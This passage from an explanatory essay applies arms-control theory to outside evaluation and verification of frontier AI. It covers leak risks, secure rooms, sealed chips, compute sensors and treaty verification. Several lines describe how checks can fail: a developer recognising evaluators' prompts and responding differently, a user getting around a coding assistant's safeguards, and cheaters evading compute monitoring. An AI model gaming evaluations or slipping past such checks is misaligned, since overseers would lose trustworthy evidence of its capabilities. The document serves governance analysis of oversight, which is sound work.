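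More evaluators mean more chances of a leak. If a developer admits four organisations, and each has a 5% chance of leaking something valuable in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. When an evaluator serves several developers, its staff could also carry secrets from one to another, a risk that already worried Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some leaks have already happened. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a task force report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model in 2023, after which the full weights appeared on a file-sharing network. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone. US prosecutors have also charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about its AI data centres,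 so a developer that admits no evaluators can still lose its secrets.

Sometimes the inspector belongs to a rival. A Chinese developer that opened its internal systems to CAISI, part of the US government, would be in much the same position as a state that admits an enemy's inspectors.

### Two variables that predict agreement

The technology itself affects whether states can agree to limit it, according to Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*. (Jane Vaynman also co-wrote the model of the transparency–security trade-off.) They use two variables:

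- Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If it is low, inspectors have to see more.
- Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is high, inspectors come across more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

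Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, and compared them with the record of negotiations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear fuel production) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970) |

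Another reason the United States dropped its demand for inspections before SALT I was that satellites had become able to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the two used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites.

Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart over the same period. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle, and the United States struggled to prove that the Shuttle wasn't a weapon. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about other military and civilian systems.

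Civilian and military uses of nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But states accepted inspections of these plants because inspectors would learn little else about their armed forces. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear industry's secrets, but it raised no wider military concern.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors could tell a military AI system from a civilian one only by examining its inner workings, and similar algorithms will run in many weapons and products. Civilian systems can also be converted very quickly. For example, a user who gets around a programming assistant's safeguards can use it for hacking without building anything.

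Low distinguishability between permitted and forbidden uses matters less for a capability evaluation than for a ban on military AI. If a danger threshold depends on whether a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, evaluators can test that without knowing how the developer intends to use the model. But low distinguishability is a problem for audits of internal use, because permitted research and a forbidden training run may use the same chips and much of the same code.

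High integration is a problem for both, though perhaps a smaller one for private audits. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about military secrets and then about economic ones, and an evaluator at an AI company mostly sees economic secrets. The closest precedent is the chemical industry, which has many civilian uses and few military ones. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but the Chemical Weapons Convention still passed.

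AI was not one of the 24 technologies, so the prediction is an extrapolation from five cases in the dead zone. One of them, biotechnology, produced a treaty, but without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments police what states do with AI instead of what they possess. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack applies a similar approach to a company. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that anyone enforcing such rules can respond only after the damage.

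### When the evidence is the secret

American inspectors at Votkinsk could recognise a banned missile by its dimensions, which revealed little else about it. Some questions about AI can also be answered without revealing much, such as whether a released model is the one that evaluators tested. For other questions, the evidence of risk is itself what rivals want to know, like the details that Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

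Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access could help someone steal a model or reconstruct the methods behind it. These are some of their ratings:

| What evaluators can see | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of methods | A main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Medium | Low | Someone trains a copy on the answers |
| Weights and other internals | High | Medium | Someone copies the weights or the architecture |
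| Training data | — | High | The data and methods serve as a blueprint |
| Evaluation results | — | Medium | The results show what the developer can do and where it is heading |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | An intruder keeps access that is hard to detect |

A secure room can stop an evaluator from copying weights, which are enormous files. It is much less useful against the risks from training data and evaluation results, because an evaluator can remember a short idea about how to train a model. This may be why Anthropic, which gives METR broad access to its systems, still withholds its model architecture.

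The ratings are only indicative. They come from three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all, and some of the threats are theoretical. Google supported the project.

### What outsiders can learn without permission

Large data centres, like the battleships of the 1920s, are hard to hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect states to be able to roughly track one another's investments in chips and electricity. But they find that outsiders can't reliably tell what a data centre is computing.

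Outsiders can also test public AI products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three limits of such tests. They miss models that the developer uses only internally. A dishonest developer might recognise an evaluator's prompts or network address and respond differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests. And a model's answers don't reveal how the developer trained it.

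Even accurate knowledge may soon be out of date. Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. If a dangerous model needs 8,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, 1,000 chips will be enough after three years, and the project will soon be too small for these checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that earlier research doesn't assess how little computing power a violation can need before verification becomes infeasible.

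Rapid progress also makes cheating more tempting. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, suppose that a forbidden system is worth 20, each attempt to build it costs 1, and a cheater loses 10 if its rival finds out. (For simplicity, future gains count in full.) If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the cheater expects to gain

0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1.

It also expects to lose at least 0.1 × 10 = 1, because the model assumes that success becomes known, so monitoring isn't needed to deter it. If the chance of success is 50%, the expected gain rises to 9. Monitoring must then catch 80% of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded, since

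(0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) × 10 = 9.

AI could be harder still to monitor, because a developer can keep a successful model secret.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will want a way out of any agreement they sign, because their views of AI's risks and benefits will probably shift faster than their views in other fields. A developer that expects its own position to change has a similar reason to prefer a short contract with its evaluators.

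### Secure rooms, sealed chips and separate teams

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) say in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that the safest place for outsiders to examine a model is on the developer's premises. They considered this unfeasible at the time without a global framework, because governments might suspect foreign evaluators of spying, and recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. METR has since moved into Anthropic's offices, so on-site work is feasible when a company invites evaluators it trusts. We can infer little from this about whether a Chinese evaluator could work at an American company.

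Tlaie and Farrell also review technologies for testing a model remotely without exposing it. They judged in March 2025 that none was fully ready:

| Technology | How it would protect the model | State in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Evaluators run tests on data that stay encrypted | Far from ready for modern language models |
| Trusted execution environment | Tests run in a sealed part of a computer that even its operator can't read | Most promising, but unproven for models with billions of parameters |
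| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves a test result without revealing the model | Proposals exist, but may not work at the scale of leading models |

Four months later, Baker and colleagues wrote that some versions of the security features built into AI chips were already common. But they warned that using these features for verification raises unsolved technical problems, including the risk that a supplier has tampered with the chip.

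A sealed environment could protect both the developer and the evaluator if it also held the evaluator's test questions, which the developer could otherwise use in training. This approach works best for fixed tests that need little human judgement. Much of what METR learned at Anthropic came from interviews and internal documents, which a sealed environment cannot replace.

Zero-knowledge proofs for AI share a weakness with the warhead tests. Even a perfect proof that one model scored below a danger threshold shows nothing about the developer's other models. If the evaluators elicited the model's abilities badly, the proof confirms only the low score. Evaluators can at least detect a swapped model by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, as Tlaie and Farrell suggest.

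Hurel and colleagues recommend more ordinary precautions, most of them familiar from computer security. Developers would provide environments from which evaluators can't export anything, limit access to what each task requires, and make passwords expire automatically. The two sides would share responsibility for logging sessions, destroying data afterwards, and agreeing on non-compete clauses. Hurel and colleagues report no trials of these precautions, and they list collecting data on how well the controls work as future work.

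An evaluator could also assign separate teams to rival developers, as law firms do for clients who compete. This would be hard for small organisations such as METR, which already has six people at Anthropic. Staff who have seen only one company may not notice that its safeguards are unusually weak. Teams could share their conclusions but not the underlying methods, though METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the two are sometimes hard to separate. Strict non-compete clauses might deter the engineers evaluators most need.

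### Checking an agreement without seeing the model

Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse inspection because inspectors would have to look inside AI systems. Harack and colleagues think machines could do much of the inspecting and reveal only whether a state complied. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing beyond that. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can build such machines and get both sides to trust them.

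Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use technology, namely security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. A check that uses sensors could work like this:

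1. The developer declares its large computations, preferably in a form that protects the details.
2. A small group of computers that both sides have secured repeats parts of the declared work and checks that the results match.
3. Sensors in the data centre estimate how much computing took place in total, and the verifiers compare this with the declared amount.
4. The verifiers run the agreed safety tests on the declared model without making it public.

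Measurement error leaves room to cheat, as it did with uranium. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the estimate is accurate to within 2%, up to 2,000 chips could do undeclared work. Whistleblowers might reveal such work, but that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that they could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. They are less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

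*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. This would avoid one difficulty with the sealed boxes designed for warheads. But the records would be only raw evidence of computing use, and someone would still have to analyse them to establish compliance.

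*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a much less intrusive check, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check reveals nothing about the models running on the chip, so it would suit a rule about where chips may go but not one about what they may be used to train.

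A yes-or-no answer on compliance could let a strong developer hide how close it came to a limit and a weak one hide how far behind it was. Many of these verification methods would also work for domestic regulation, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, so governments could use them without a treaty. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification tools could be misused and that publishing research on them could help evaders.

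### Where the analogy misleads

Unlike states in arms control, AI developers have customers. A developer earns money by showing what its models can do, whereas the Soviet Union didn't need to convince buyers that its missiles worked. A developer may therefore welcome an evaluation that a state in its position would refuse. But a state that accepts inspections usually gets to inspect its rival in return, while a developer usually doesn't.

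A company can also recover some of its losses from a leak by writing penalties into the evaluator's contract and suing, whereas no court can restore a state's security after an enemy has seen its defences. But damages would do little to compensate a developer if its model weights reached a foreign government.

The largest difference is that companies are subject to law. When North Korea blocked the IAEA's special inspections, the agency could only refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The European Commission can fine a developer that withholds required information, and an American court can order one to hand over documents. A government can therefore overrule a developer that refuses inspection to protect its secrets, at least within its own borders. Legislators' willingness to act would then matter more than much of the theory of why states refuse inspections.

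Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach of procedure. Regulators could apply the same rule to companies and fine a developer for blocking an auditor without assuming that it was hiding something dangerous, as American officials mistakenly assumed about Iraq. However, a developer that was hiding something dangerous might prefer to pay the fine.

The analogy fits much better when governments treat their leading developers as national assets. An American evaluator at a Chinese developer, or the reverse, would raise almost the same problems that Coe and Vaynman describe. Each government would fear that inspectors might help the other's companies and armed forces, and neither could fine the other for refusing.
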